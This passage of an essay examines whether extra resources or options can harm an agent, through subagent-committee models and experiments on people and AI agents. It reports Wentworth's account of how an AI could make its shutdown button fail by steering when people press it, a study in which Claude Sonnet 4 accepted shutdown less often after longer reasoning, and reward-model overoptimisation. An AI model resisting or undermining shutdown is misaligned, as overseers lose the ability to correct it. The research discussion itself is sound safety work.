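The diner who would be better off without a burger on the menu orders her own lunch, but a committee member may want an option removed because the others will choose it. Similarly, a subagent may reject a free resource because of what the group will do with it, even if every subagent optimises perfectly.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

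In 2019 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, used committees to model systems that have no preference between some of their options. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the idea with two friends who have to share a pizza and who score the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
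| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The friends swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. They will never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. They refuse to swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, but they will swap mushroom for pepperoni. No single utility function describes this pair, because it would have to give two pizzas the same score whenever the pair refused to swap them in either direction. Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni would then all score the same, and the pair couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth argued that we can view any system with such gaps in its preferences as a committee of utility maximisers who each have a veto, as long as nobody can drain the system's resources through a cycle of trades.

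A committee can vote on resources in the same way. Let x be what it would do without the resource. If all four conditions hold, the committee can still do x afterwards with no added expense or effort, outsiders behave as before, and the committee is able to carry on with x as if it had received nothing. If it departs from x only when no member objects, every member ends up with x or something at least as good. So no member has reason to veto the resource, however sharply their goals conflict.

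In this argument, indifferent members count as willing. The two friends follow a stricter rule and swap only if the swap pleases both of them. Under that rule, a committee member with no use for money could block a gift of two million pounds.

Members can also veto getting rid of things. Call the member who wants paintings Paula and the member who wants a hospital Hugh, and suppose that owning a certain factory makes Paula better off by 8 and Hugh worse off by 6. Hugh would veto accepting the factory from a donor, but if the committee already owned it, Paula would veto giving it away. Disposal therefore isn't free for the committee, even if someone would take the factory at no charge, because it needs Paula's vote and would make her worse off by 8.

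### What a small cost does to the vote

Agreement across all goals breaks as soon as one of the four conditions fails, because by the converse theorem, losing any feasible outcome leaves some goal worse served. A particular group of subagents can still agree even when some outcomes are lost.

Suppose a donor offers the committee a warehouse, and the only cost is insurance. The third member, Walter, wants one particular watercolour, which he can have with or without the warehouse. The figures are in thousands of pounds.

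| | Paula | Hugh | Walter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from using the warehouse | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the insurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Net gain if Paula pays Walter 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Paula and Hugh still support the warehouse because their gains cover the holding cost. Walter has no gain to offset it, so he vetoes the warehouse. Paula can win back his vote by paying his share of the cost, and she still gains 4.

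Without payments, the committee accepts the warehouse only if each member's gain covers that member's cost, but with payments the total gain only has to cover the total cost. In this example, any insurance would lead to a veto without payments. With them, the committee could agree to insurance of up to 2 each, which brings the total cost to 6, equal to the members' total gain.

Weak dominance is fragile because it depends on indifferent members like Walter, who will vote against the resource if holding it has any cost. Suppose each member of a committee has a 90% chance, independently of the others, of gaining more from a resource than a tiny holding cost. A committee of ten will agree unanimously to take it only 35% of the time, and a committee of twenty only 12% of the time. If holding the resource were free, both would always agree.

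Payments would solve much of this problem if subagents could make them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares argues that competent agents would find a way. In one example, two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice objects. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob objects. If they accept both, Alice gains two peppers and Bob breaks even. Alice can then give Bob one pepper, so that each gains one.

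Soares thinks smart agents could agree even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

Wentworth replies in the dialogue that many real systems have no such arrangements. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, can't negotiate a trade of energy. Soares accepts this as a description of many existing systems, but expects highly capable AI systems to take available gains. The two points are compatible because they concern different kinds of subagent. Unlike two organs, a human committee can make a side payment, such as a cheque to Walter.

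Payments don't always secure agreement, even on a human committee. If clearing a factory site means Walter loses the watercolour to another buyer, no sum will compensate him, because he wants nothing else. In the warehouse example, Paula would still gain if she paid Walter 4, so he may demand more than 0.5, and the deal may collapse while they argue. Soares expects agents to settle such disputes using information about what each thinks is fair.

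### Who decides how to use the resource

Members can disagree about a resource even if holding it costs nothing. Suppose a donor offers Paula and Hugh a field next to the first-aid post. Each currently scores the committee's work at 3. They can leave the field bare at no cost or build a gallery on it. The gallery would raise Paula's score to 9 but lower Hugh's to 2, because visitors' cars would get in the way of the ambulances.

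By the inclusion theorem, accepting the field can't lower either member's best attainable score. Paula's rises from 3 to 9, and Hugh's stays at 3. But Hugh gets 3 only if the committee leaves the field bare. If the committee maximises the sum of its members' scores, it will build the gallery, which gives Paula 9 and Hugh 2, for a total of 11 rather than 6. It will also build the gallery if it maximises the product, which is 18 rather than 9. Hugh can foresee this, so he should vote against accepting the field.

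Neither member has made a mistake. This case violates the condition that the chooser can ignore unwanted options. Hugh would ignore the gallery, but the committee makes the choice.

If Hugh keeps a veto over how the committee uses the field, he can safely vote to accept it, because at worst he vetoes the gallery and everyone stays at 3. If the members can also transfer points from their scores to each other, Paula can offer him between 1 and 6 points to let her build. A transfer of 2, for example, would leave her with 7 and him with 4.

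This veto works because everyone knows that the field stays bare if Hugh uses it. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. If the first-aid post's lease ran out on the day the field arrived, the committee would have to do something new, and a veto wouldn't determine what. Thornley instead defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. If the committee tossed a fair coin whenever its members disagreed, Hugh could expect 2.5 from accepting the field, and he would vote against it again.

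### Multiplying instead of adding

Another way to protect members is to combine their goals with a gentler rule. Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" multiplies their scores instead of adding them. In *Respecting your local preferences*, Garrabrant imagines an agent two-thirds of which wants to save the world, while the other third wants to play video games. The larger part first proposes to take all the agent's time because it is the majority, but the parts end up bargaining instead.

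Suppose each part cares only about its own share of the time, and let t be the share spent on saving the world. A weighted sum of the two shares is highest when t = 1, so the games get nothing. The weighted product,

t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3),

is highest when t = ⅔. With 12 free hours a day, the agent spends 8 on the world and 4 on games. If it somehow gains 6 more free hours, the figures rise to 12 and 6, so both parts should welcome the extra time.

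The product is zero if any part gets nothing, so the rule never selects an option that leaves one part with nothing when another option gives every part something. This protects Hugh less than a veto would, because the product rule still selects the gallery, which makes him worse off. Giving Hugh more weight helps, but if the committee can also draw lots between the gallery and the bare field, he needs six-sevenths of the weight to be fully protected.

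The result also depends on the starting point from which gains are measured. If Paula and Hugh measure their gains from the 3 they already had, the gallery is worth 6 to her and −1 to him. A rule that rejects any outcome that puts someone below zero will then leave the field bare, as Hugh's veto would. Bargaining theorists have studied which rules never make anyone worse off when a group's options grow. One such rule gives every member the same gain over a fixed starting point and makes that gain as large as possible.

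### Contracts that give up vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members with vetoes can all do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Suppose that on half their evenings David and John have a mushroom pizza and are offered a swap for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered a swap for pepperoni. With vetoes they refuse every offer, so David averages 2 and John averages 1.5.

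Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They would then eat anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David would average 2.5 and John 2.

This simple contract can fail if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the friends start with anchovy on three evenings out of four. David averages 2.5 with the vetoes but only 2.25 with the contract, because he gives up anchovy too often. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability one-third, they still eat anchovy three-quarters of the time, and pepperoni again replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

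Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group acts like a single utility maximiser. Hugh would therefore also have a reason to give up the veto that protects him.

Suppose the committee expects a donor to offer one field, which will suit either a gallery or a hospital. A gallery would give Paula 9 and Hugh 2, and a hospital would give Paula 2 and Hugh 9. If both keep their vetoes, they build nothing and each stays at 3. If both give up their vetoes in advance and the two kinds of field are equally likely, each can expect 5.5. Hugh should agree to give up his veto as long as the chance of a hospital field is more than one in seven.

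Once Hugh has signed, he has no protection against getting 2 if the field suits a gallery. The contract gives him a favourable average instead of a guarantee that covers every case. If the committee goes further and adopts a single utility function, the inclusion theorem applies to that function, so the committee's best score can never fall when its resources grow, although Hugh's still can.

Compensation can restore the guarantee. Suppose the contract requires whoever gains from a building to pay the other member 1. If the committee builds a gallery, Paula gets 8 and Hugh gets 3. If it builds a hospital, Paula gets 3 and Hugh gets 8. Each member still averages 5.5, but neither can get less than 3. But the payment has to cover what a member has lost compared with never having had the field, and after a few years the members may disagree about how much that is.

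A narrower contract would also help. John gives up his veto over one particular swap, so he can still refuse to exchange a sausage pizza for a cheese one. Hugh could give up his veto over fields and keep it over everything else. This would protect him against resources nobody thought of when they signed.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The friends are inconsistent, because they look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. If they always looked ahead, they might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of swapping it for sausage, and its value to them would change during the evening. The contract would then have to allow for changing values.

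The members may also have different beliefs. If Hugh thinks there is only a 5% chance of a hospital field, he expects 2.35 from giving up his veto and won't sign, whatever Paula believes. Wentworth and Lorell note that different beliefs also allow bets and insurance, which might still make a deal possible. Bargaining could break down for other reasons.

### Planning ahead without a single utility function

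Thornley has a practical reason to dispute the argument. His proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown relies on their lacking certain preferences, so it would fail if they had an incentive to acquire them. According to a comment on Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), he objected that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto rule. In the 2025 paper, he argues that an agent can avoid bad sequences of trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

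Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer them anchovy and then pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they can agree to accept both offers without settling how anchovy ranks against the other two. But once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it, so in effect he has to give up his veto over the second offer.

Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past plans affect present choices in this way. Thornley replies that its rationality hardly matters for designing AI systems, where the important question is whether we can train them to do it.

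Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a rule. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, and picks any that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never pursues a plan that is worse by its own preferences than another it could have followed, even though its preferences still have gaps. The agent's choices never fill in those gaps unless options appear that it hadn't foreseen, in which case its earlier choices may fill in some of the gaps, up to a limit. An unexpected windfall can have this effect because new resources bring new options.

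But avoiding plans that are bad for the group doesn't protect each member. The committee has four plans before it knows which kind of field it will get.

| Plan | Paula's average | Hugh's average |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Build only if the field suits a gallery | 6 | 2.5 |
| Build only if the field suits a hospital | 2.5 | 6 |
| Build in either case | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the committee prefers one plan to another only when both members do, Petersen's rule excludes the plan to build nothing, because both members prefer building in either case. The rule allows the other three plans, including the one that leaves Hugh with 2.5. A veto over plans would exclude that one too, but Hugh would still get 2 half the time under the remaining plan.

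Wentworth's shutdown post describes how an AI system could make its shutdown button fail when people need it, without changing how often they press it on average. Suppose the system doesn't care whether people press the button, but cares what happens when they don't. It could arrange for them to press it in situations where it expects to achieve little, and prevent them from pressing it where it expects to achieve a lot.

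### When every member is indifferent

Thornley's proposal uses the fact that members who are indifferent to a resource will oppose acquiring it if doing so has a small downside. He wants AI systems to have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. We can think of such a system as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, where each member cares only about what happens if shutdown comes at that time.

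In Thornley's example, a system that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for only one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A system that maximised the average would resist, but the committee wouldn't, because both members would lose a paperclip by resisting and neither cares how likely the other's case is. Every member is in Walter's position when it comes to extra running time, so they refuse it if they would have to give up anything to get it. If they lost nothing by resisting, they would have no grounds for a veto, which is why Thornley's result covers only cases where resisting means losing something.

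A strict unanimity rule would also make the system refuse useful investments. Suppose building a machine uses up one paperclip at the first step, and the machine makes five at the second. The member that cares about short runs loses 1, while the member that cares about long runs gains 4. Thornley therefore argues for a stronger condition, under which the system maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. If it treats the two run lengths as equally likely, the average net gain is 1.5 paperclips, so it builds the machine, but it still doesn't give up paperclips to resist shutdown.

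### Members that are themselves committees

A committee member may have subagents of its own. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies when every member gains by joining a larger agent. This differs from asking whether members gain by acquiring a resource, but both questions involve a similar test of unanimity.

In this model, an agent is a probability distribution that gives more probability to the outcomes the agent favours. The agent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A group's probability for each outcome is the product of its members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. A member gains by joining if its average score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

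Suppose Paula and Hugh both mainly want a library.

| | Library | Gallery | Ward | Paula's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Hugh alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Together, multiplying | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 | −0.318 |
| Together, averaging | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

If they multiply their probabilities with equal weights, the library becomes more likely than either would have made it alone, and Paula gains. By symmetry, Hugh gains as much. If they average their probabilities instead, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Multiplying can't either when there are only two possible outcomes, because the group's probability for each outcome lies between the members' own. Lee and colleagues also show that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights makes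 everyone gain, so adjusting members' influence won't always win everyone's consent.

Another of their theorems shows that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. The same can happen when a committee acquires something. Suppose Hugh votes on behalf of the doctors and the nurses, and a donated scanner would be worth 3 to the doctors and -1 to the nurses, who would have extra work. The total is 2, so Hugh votes yes. If Paula has no objection, the committee accepts the scanner unanimously and the nurses are worse off. If the nurses had their own seat, they could veto the scanner until the doctors paid them at least 1.

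## Experiments that give people and AI agents more

We can give Paula and Hugh whatever scores we like, so examples like theirs show only how more resources could hurt someone. We need experiments to find out how often that happens.

A clean test would give a randomly chosen half of a group a resource they can ignore, then check whether that half does worse than the other half by its own standards. The choice has to be random because people who seek out extra options may differ from people who don't. The resource has to be optional because the claim covers only resources that an agent can ignore. The standards have to be the recipients' own because a change can hurt someone else without hurting them. For example, if a shop sells less after widening its range, the shop has lost something, but the customers who kept their money may not have.

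Even a perfect test of this kind measures only the average effect. If a gift makes nine people better off by 1 each and a tenth worse off by 9, the average effect is zero, but the tenth person still has a reason to veto the gift.

A third group that holds the resource but can't use it, such as people with money in a locked account, would also help. If this group does badly too, the harm comes from holding the resource. If only the people who can use it do badly, they are using it badly, and the resource wouldn't harm a better chooser. Most experiments lack such a group, so we have to look for other clues.

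### Jams and chocolates

The best-known experiment on too much choice took place in an upscale grocery store. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with 6 jams at some times and 24 at others, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

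The people who stopped at the two tables may have differed, since the larger table drew in some who would have walked past the smaller one. Counting everyone who walked by avoids this problem, and the gap is still wide, about 2% against 12%.

A bigger weakness of the jam study, as a test of whether more options hurt the chooser, is that it measured sales. A shopper who leaves without jam may be no worse off. The coupon also worked for any jam of the brand, so both groups could buy the same jams. The display changed how many jams they had to think about at once, so the study bears on the attention that extra options take up and hardly at all on the other conditions.

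Iyengar and Lepper's experiment comes closer to the standard, because it asked the choosers what they thought. People who picked from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who picked from 6, but they found it harder and more frustrating, and were less satisfied with the chocolate they got. Later, 12% of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those who picked from 6. Nobody had to consider all 30, so apparently these people either couldn't ignore the extra chocolates or minded having rejected them.

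Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd tried to repeat the jam and chocolate experiments and found no sign of the effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis, they pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments, and the average effect was close to zero. Collins (2014) argued in *Not the jam study again* that speakers on behavioural science should stop telling the jam story or qualify it heavily.

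However, the results of the experiments in the meta-analysis varied more than chance would explain. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) looked for the reason in a later meta-analysis and found that larger assortments do more harm when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they like, or people want to choose with as little effort as possible.

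This suggests that each of the earlier theories of thinking costs fits some people. Someone buying a familiar kind of jam resembles Ergin and Sarver's diner, who stops thinking when more thought isn't worthwhile, while someone comparing pension plans may be more like Ortoleva's phone customer, who thinks too much.

### Cash and lottery prizes

Money should be the easiest resource to hold without harm, since people can leave it in a bank. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,243 Americans in poverty to receive a single payment of $2,000, one of $500, or nothing. For the median participant, $2,000 was two months' household income. The researchers then surveyed participants about their finances, state of mind, ability to think clearly and physical health.

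This is a nearly clean test of whether more resources can hurt, because nobody had to spend the money and the participants judged their own lives. Fortune (2022) reported that both payments led to more anxiety without any lasting financial benefit, and that $2,000 did no better than $500. The researchers wrote that the cash hadn't made outcomes objectively worse, but that "in some situations it made recipients feel worse".

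They concluded that the payments were too small to change people's lives but reminded them how much more they needed. Suppose a parent owes $5,000 and has learned not to think about it. A gift of $500 forces the parent to decide which tenth of the debt to pay, and the rest is then hard to forget. If this explanation is right, the gift enlarged the parent's feasible set but also changed the standard by which they judged it, and the inclusion theorem assumes a fixed standard. Giving the $500 away wouldn't undo the harm, because the parent would still be thinking about the debt.

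We can't tell from the study whether the money would have had the same effect in a locked account. People this poor probably spent much of it, so some of the distress may have come from spending decisions.

Other American trials have found that cash did little good, not that it did harm. The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* describes a trial in Compton, California, that paid people $500 a month for two years and found no significant effect on their psychological well-being, assets or financial security. This result is consistent with the claim that more resources never hurt, since the claim allows for extra resources making no difference.

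Larger sums seem to help. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

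A lottery assigns its prizes at random, and the winners were free to leave the money in the bank. Side effects such as burglary and resentment had many years to appear. The winners were still better off on average, but that doesn't rule out that some of them would have been better off losing.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in the size of the payments, the time that had passed and the people involved. A small payment may hurt by making people more aware of needs that only a larger one would meet. But in the American trial, people given $2,000 did no better than those given $500, so if money starts to help at some point, that point is probably above two months' income for people like the participants.

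### More offers in a simulated market

AI agents are easier to test than people because researchers can give the same agent the same task with and without the extra resource. Most current agents are language models (AI systems that read and write text) connected to software that lets them act.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents order meals for customers and others represent restaurants. Each customer wants certain dishes and amenities, such as live music or parking. The customer's agent has instructions to find a restaurant that offers all of them at the lowest price. The customer's utility from an order is

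U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the value of a suitable meal, which they set at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes usually cost $20, a suitable order at that price is worth 20 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth −20.

In an experiment with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues varied how many search results each agent saw at first. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o agents, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. If all 100 customers would have received suitable $20 meals from the short list, a 44% fall would be equivalent to 22 of them receiving unsuitable $20 meals instead.

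An agent could have stopped after the first three results, and the researchers judged it by the goal they had given it, so this too is close to a clean test. The restaurants charged nothing for an enquiry, so the condition that failed was the chooser's ability to ignore unwanted options.

Bansal and colleagues found two patterns that may explain the losses. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants, however many they saw, and some made poor choices about which to contact. All the models favoured whichever offer arrived first. In a separate test, they accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and usually ignored the third almost completely. An agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to receive an unsuitable offer first. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every restaurant on its list, but this didn't improve its results.

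So the longer list would have done no harm if the agents had ignored most of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the test with 100 results, and all of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so we can infer little about the newest agents from the size of the losses.

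### Longer lists of answers

A newer model, GPT-5.4, also does worse with more options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models hospital records and a list of possible diagnoses, exactly one of which was correct.

| Diagnoses on the list | 5 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's accuracy | 98.5% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

Three smaller models held up much less well. With 640 diagnoses, they scored about 9%, 2% and 0%.

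These figures overstate the harm from extra options. With a list of five diagnoses, the model can rule out every other diagnosis, and the longer list removes this information. Even a perfect reasoner with incomplete records would do worse without it. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would give the model the original five diagnoses, state that the answer is among them, and then list 635 more. Any drop in accuracy would then come from the model's failure to ignore the additions.

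But at least some of the loss comes from poor comparison. Lin and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly through the lists, yet one of the small models picked about four-fifths of its answers from the first fifth of a list of 160 options. They also tried a tournament, in which the model picks a winner from each small group of options and then compares the winners. With 160 options, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, another of the small models, by roughly 20 percentage points. A tournament adds no information about the patient, so the model must have been losing those 20 points by comparing options badly.

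Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes much closer to testing an unused resource. They kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) of irrelevant text. When the task was to find the right passage to answer a question, the best of the three small models stayed within half a point of its original 99%, and another gained 6 points on average. On the diagnosis task all three got worse, by averages of 2.5 to 6.5 points, but with only 200 cases these losses are near the margin of error. The irrelevant text was shorter than 155 extra diagnoses would be, but making the options wordier also failed to reproduce the steady decline that came from adding more of them. Text that the models could leave unused did much less harm than extra options that they had to compare.

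### Tools that an agent doesn't need

An agent's tools are programs it can run, for example to send a message or buy a share. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 office and shopping tasks for agents with access to more than 300 tools. To test whether spare tools, which the tasks didn't require, do harm, they started with no spare tools and gradually added them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed markedly fewer tasks once they had more than 300 tools to choose from. The newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 did about as well as they had without the spare tools.

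This is a clean test because the agents kept every tool they needed and could ignore the rest. It suggests that newer models have largely overcome this difficulty, although Li and colleagues tested only four models.

Spare tools still have a holding cost. The descriptions of all the tools come to about 30,000 tokens, and an agent reads them again each time it decides what to do next. Over a typical task with 12 such steps, that adds up to 360,000 tokens. Providers charge about a tenth of the full price for text that a model has already read, so the bill is equivalent to

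30,000 × (1 + 11 × 0.1) = 63,000

tokens at full price. The agent's own writing, about 900 tokens at six times the price, costs the equivalent of only 5,400. The owner pays for every description whether or not the agent uses the tool.

The owner can easily delete a tool's description, but it is hard to know which tools are surplus. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 tools that seemed most relevant to a task, its success rate fell from 55% to 13%. With 60 tools it was 28%, and when the model could search for tools as it worked, it was 37%. Some tasks need tools that don't look relevant at first. For instance, the agent may have to unblock a recipient before sending a message. The agent should therefore keep the tools. In the earlier bound, V(r′) ≥ V(r) − min(d, h), the holding cost h is the burden of reading 63,000 tokens, while the disposal cost d is the loss of a large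 share of the tasks.

Other tests have found losses from longer lists of tools, mostly in smaller or older models. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% of the time among 100, and the two other models lost about as much. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent model, picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% of the time when a search system adjusted the length of the list, usually making it shorter. But a shorter list that contains the right tool also makes guessing easier, so part of this gain may come from the same sort of hint as in the diagnosis test.

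Extra documents provide a better test, because a search engine puts the most relevant ones first and the model can stop reading. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) compares models that receive 10 documents with models that receive 100. With one standard search method, the chance that the documents included something useful rose from 94% to 100%, but the accuracy of the answers fell from 66% to 50%. The 100 documents included the original 10, so the model did worse because it couldn't disregard the other 90.

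### Memory and money in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents can run a small business for months of simulated time. Each agent has a vending machine and $500, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices, and tries to finish with as much money and stock as possible. At every step it sees the last 30,000 tokens of its history.

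Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. A language model has to process everything in its context, whereas a person can remember last month's emails without having to keep thinking about them. The test is therefore about the demands that more text places on attention, and about whether the agent can ignore old information.

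The evidence is weak because each memory size had only five runs and the results varied enormously. At the standard size, two runs made money and the other three failed early. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up was also barely correlated (0.17) with the day it stopped selling. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. A typical failure began when an agent thought a delivery had arrived before it had and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist, and one agent reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

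The same paper reports a test similar to the cash experiments, but with an AI agent. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when it started with $100 than with $500. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the difference was within the noise, so the extra cash did no visible harm. Abolishing the daily fee didn't increase sales either, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

Backlund and Petersson compared sales here because a richer agent's final wealth would automatically be higher. But wealth is the agent's goal. An agent that sold nothing would still finish with more if it started with $2,500 rather than $500. So even if the extra money had made the agent idle, it would have been worse off by its own standard only if it lost more in profits than the extra cash it started with.

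The simulation's designers included a version of the jam study by programming customers to buy up to 50% less when the machine offers too many kinds of product. An agent in the simulation therefore has a good reason to keep its range small, but this isn't evidence about real shoppers, for whom the average effect of a larger range is close to zero.

We can't study the side effects of holding resources with a lone agent running one vending machine, because nobody reacts to its wealth. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a successor called Vending-Bench 2 has an Arena version in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Researchers could test for side effects in such a market by giving one agent extra money, letting the others see it, and checking whether they cut their prices.

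### More time to think

Language models usually do better when they can write out their reasoning before answering. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, they asked models how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always 2, but they added irrelevant statements about probability to the question.

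The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in three ways. In the first, they gave each model a token budget and told it to use all the tokens. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with a lot of reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, it fell to about 80%. This isn't a test of free disposal, because the model had to use its whole budget, just as Alice would have had to eat both eggs in the sheep's shop.

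In the second version, the researchers didn't mention a budget. They collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter and longer ones. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. But the researchers didn't set the length of these answers, and a model may write more when its reasoning goes wrong. The results on logic puzzles make this explanation plausible. All nine models were less accurate in their longer answers, yet the three Claude models and OpenAI's o3-mini tended to become more accurate when the researchers raised the budget.

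In the third version, which is the cleanest, the researchers offered budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and told the models they didn't need to use all the tokens. The Claude models still got worse at counting fruit as the budget grew, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did so only when there were several irrelevant statements. OpenAI's models stayed accurate, and they did better with larger budgets when the distraction was computer code.

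The larger budget was not harmful in itself, since a model that stopped after a few words would have done equally well with 1,024 or 16,384 tokens. The Claude models did worse because they used the extra reasoning badly. Their written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently in an attempt to use everything in the question.

More information sometimes prevented the harm from longer reasoning. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Showing it other students' grades largely prevented this, and the same approach worked for most of the other models.

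Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. That drop may worry its developers, but we can't count it as the model doing worse by its own goal. The model's goals may have changed while it was reasoning, if the drop reflects its goals at all.

The researchers designed these tasks to make models err, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. So thinking longer can hurt even when it is optional, but probably not often. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The differences between the Claude and OpenAI models suggest that the problem depends on how developers train a model.

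### Many answers and an imperfect judge

A model can also use extra computing power to answer the same question many times, after which a second model, the scorer, picks the answer it scores highest. This is called *best-of-N*, where N is the number of answers. If the scorer is perfect, the inclusion theorem implies that more answers can't make the result worse. But an imperfect scorer may pick an answer because it scored that answer too highly, which is an example of the optimiser's curse.

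Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large scorer as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. As best-of-N pushed the smaller scorers' ratings up, the true quality of the chosen answers rose at first and could then fall. The improvement over a single answer roughly followed the formula

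R = d(k − md), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N),

and k and m depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at d = k/2m and is back where it started at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with N, the decline can take a very long time. If quality peaked at 150 answers, for example, the formula implies that it would take about 26 million to lose the whole gain.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found a case in which generating extra answers made a model less accurate than generating only one. They generated 8,192 answers to each maths question with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and tested scorers of four sizes, as well as a more cautious way of choosing among the answers. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

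| Size of scorer (parameters) | School maths, best-of-N | School maths, cautious | Harder maths, best-of-N | Harder maths, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
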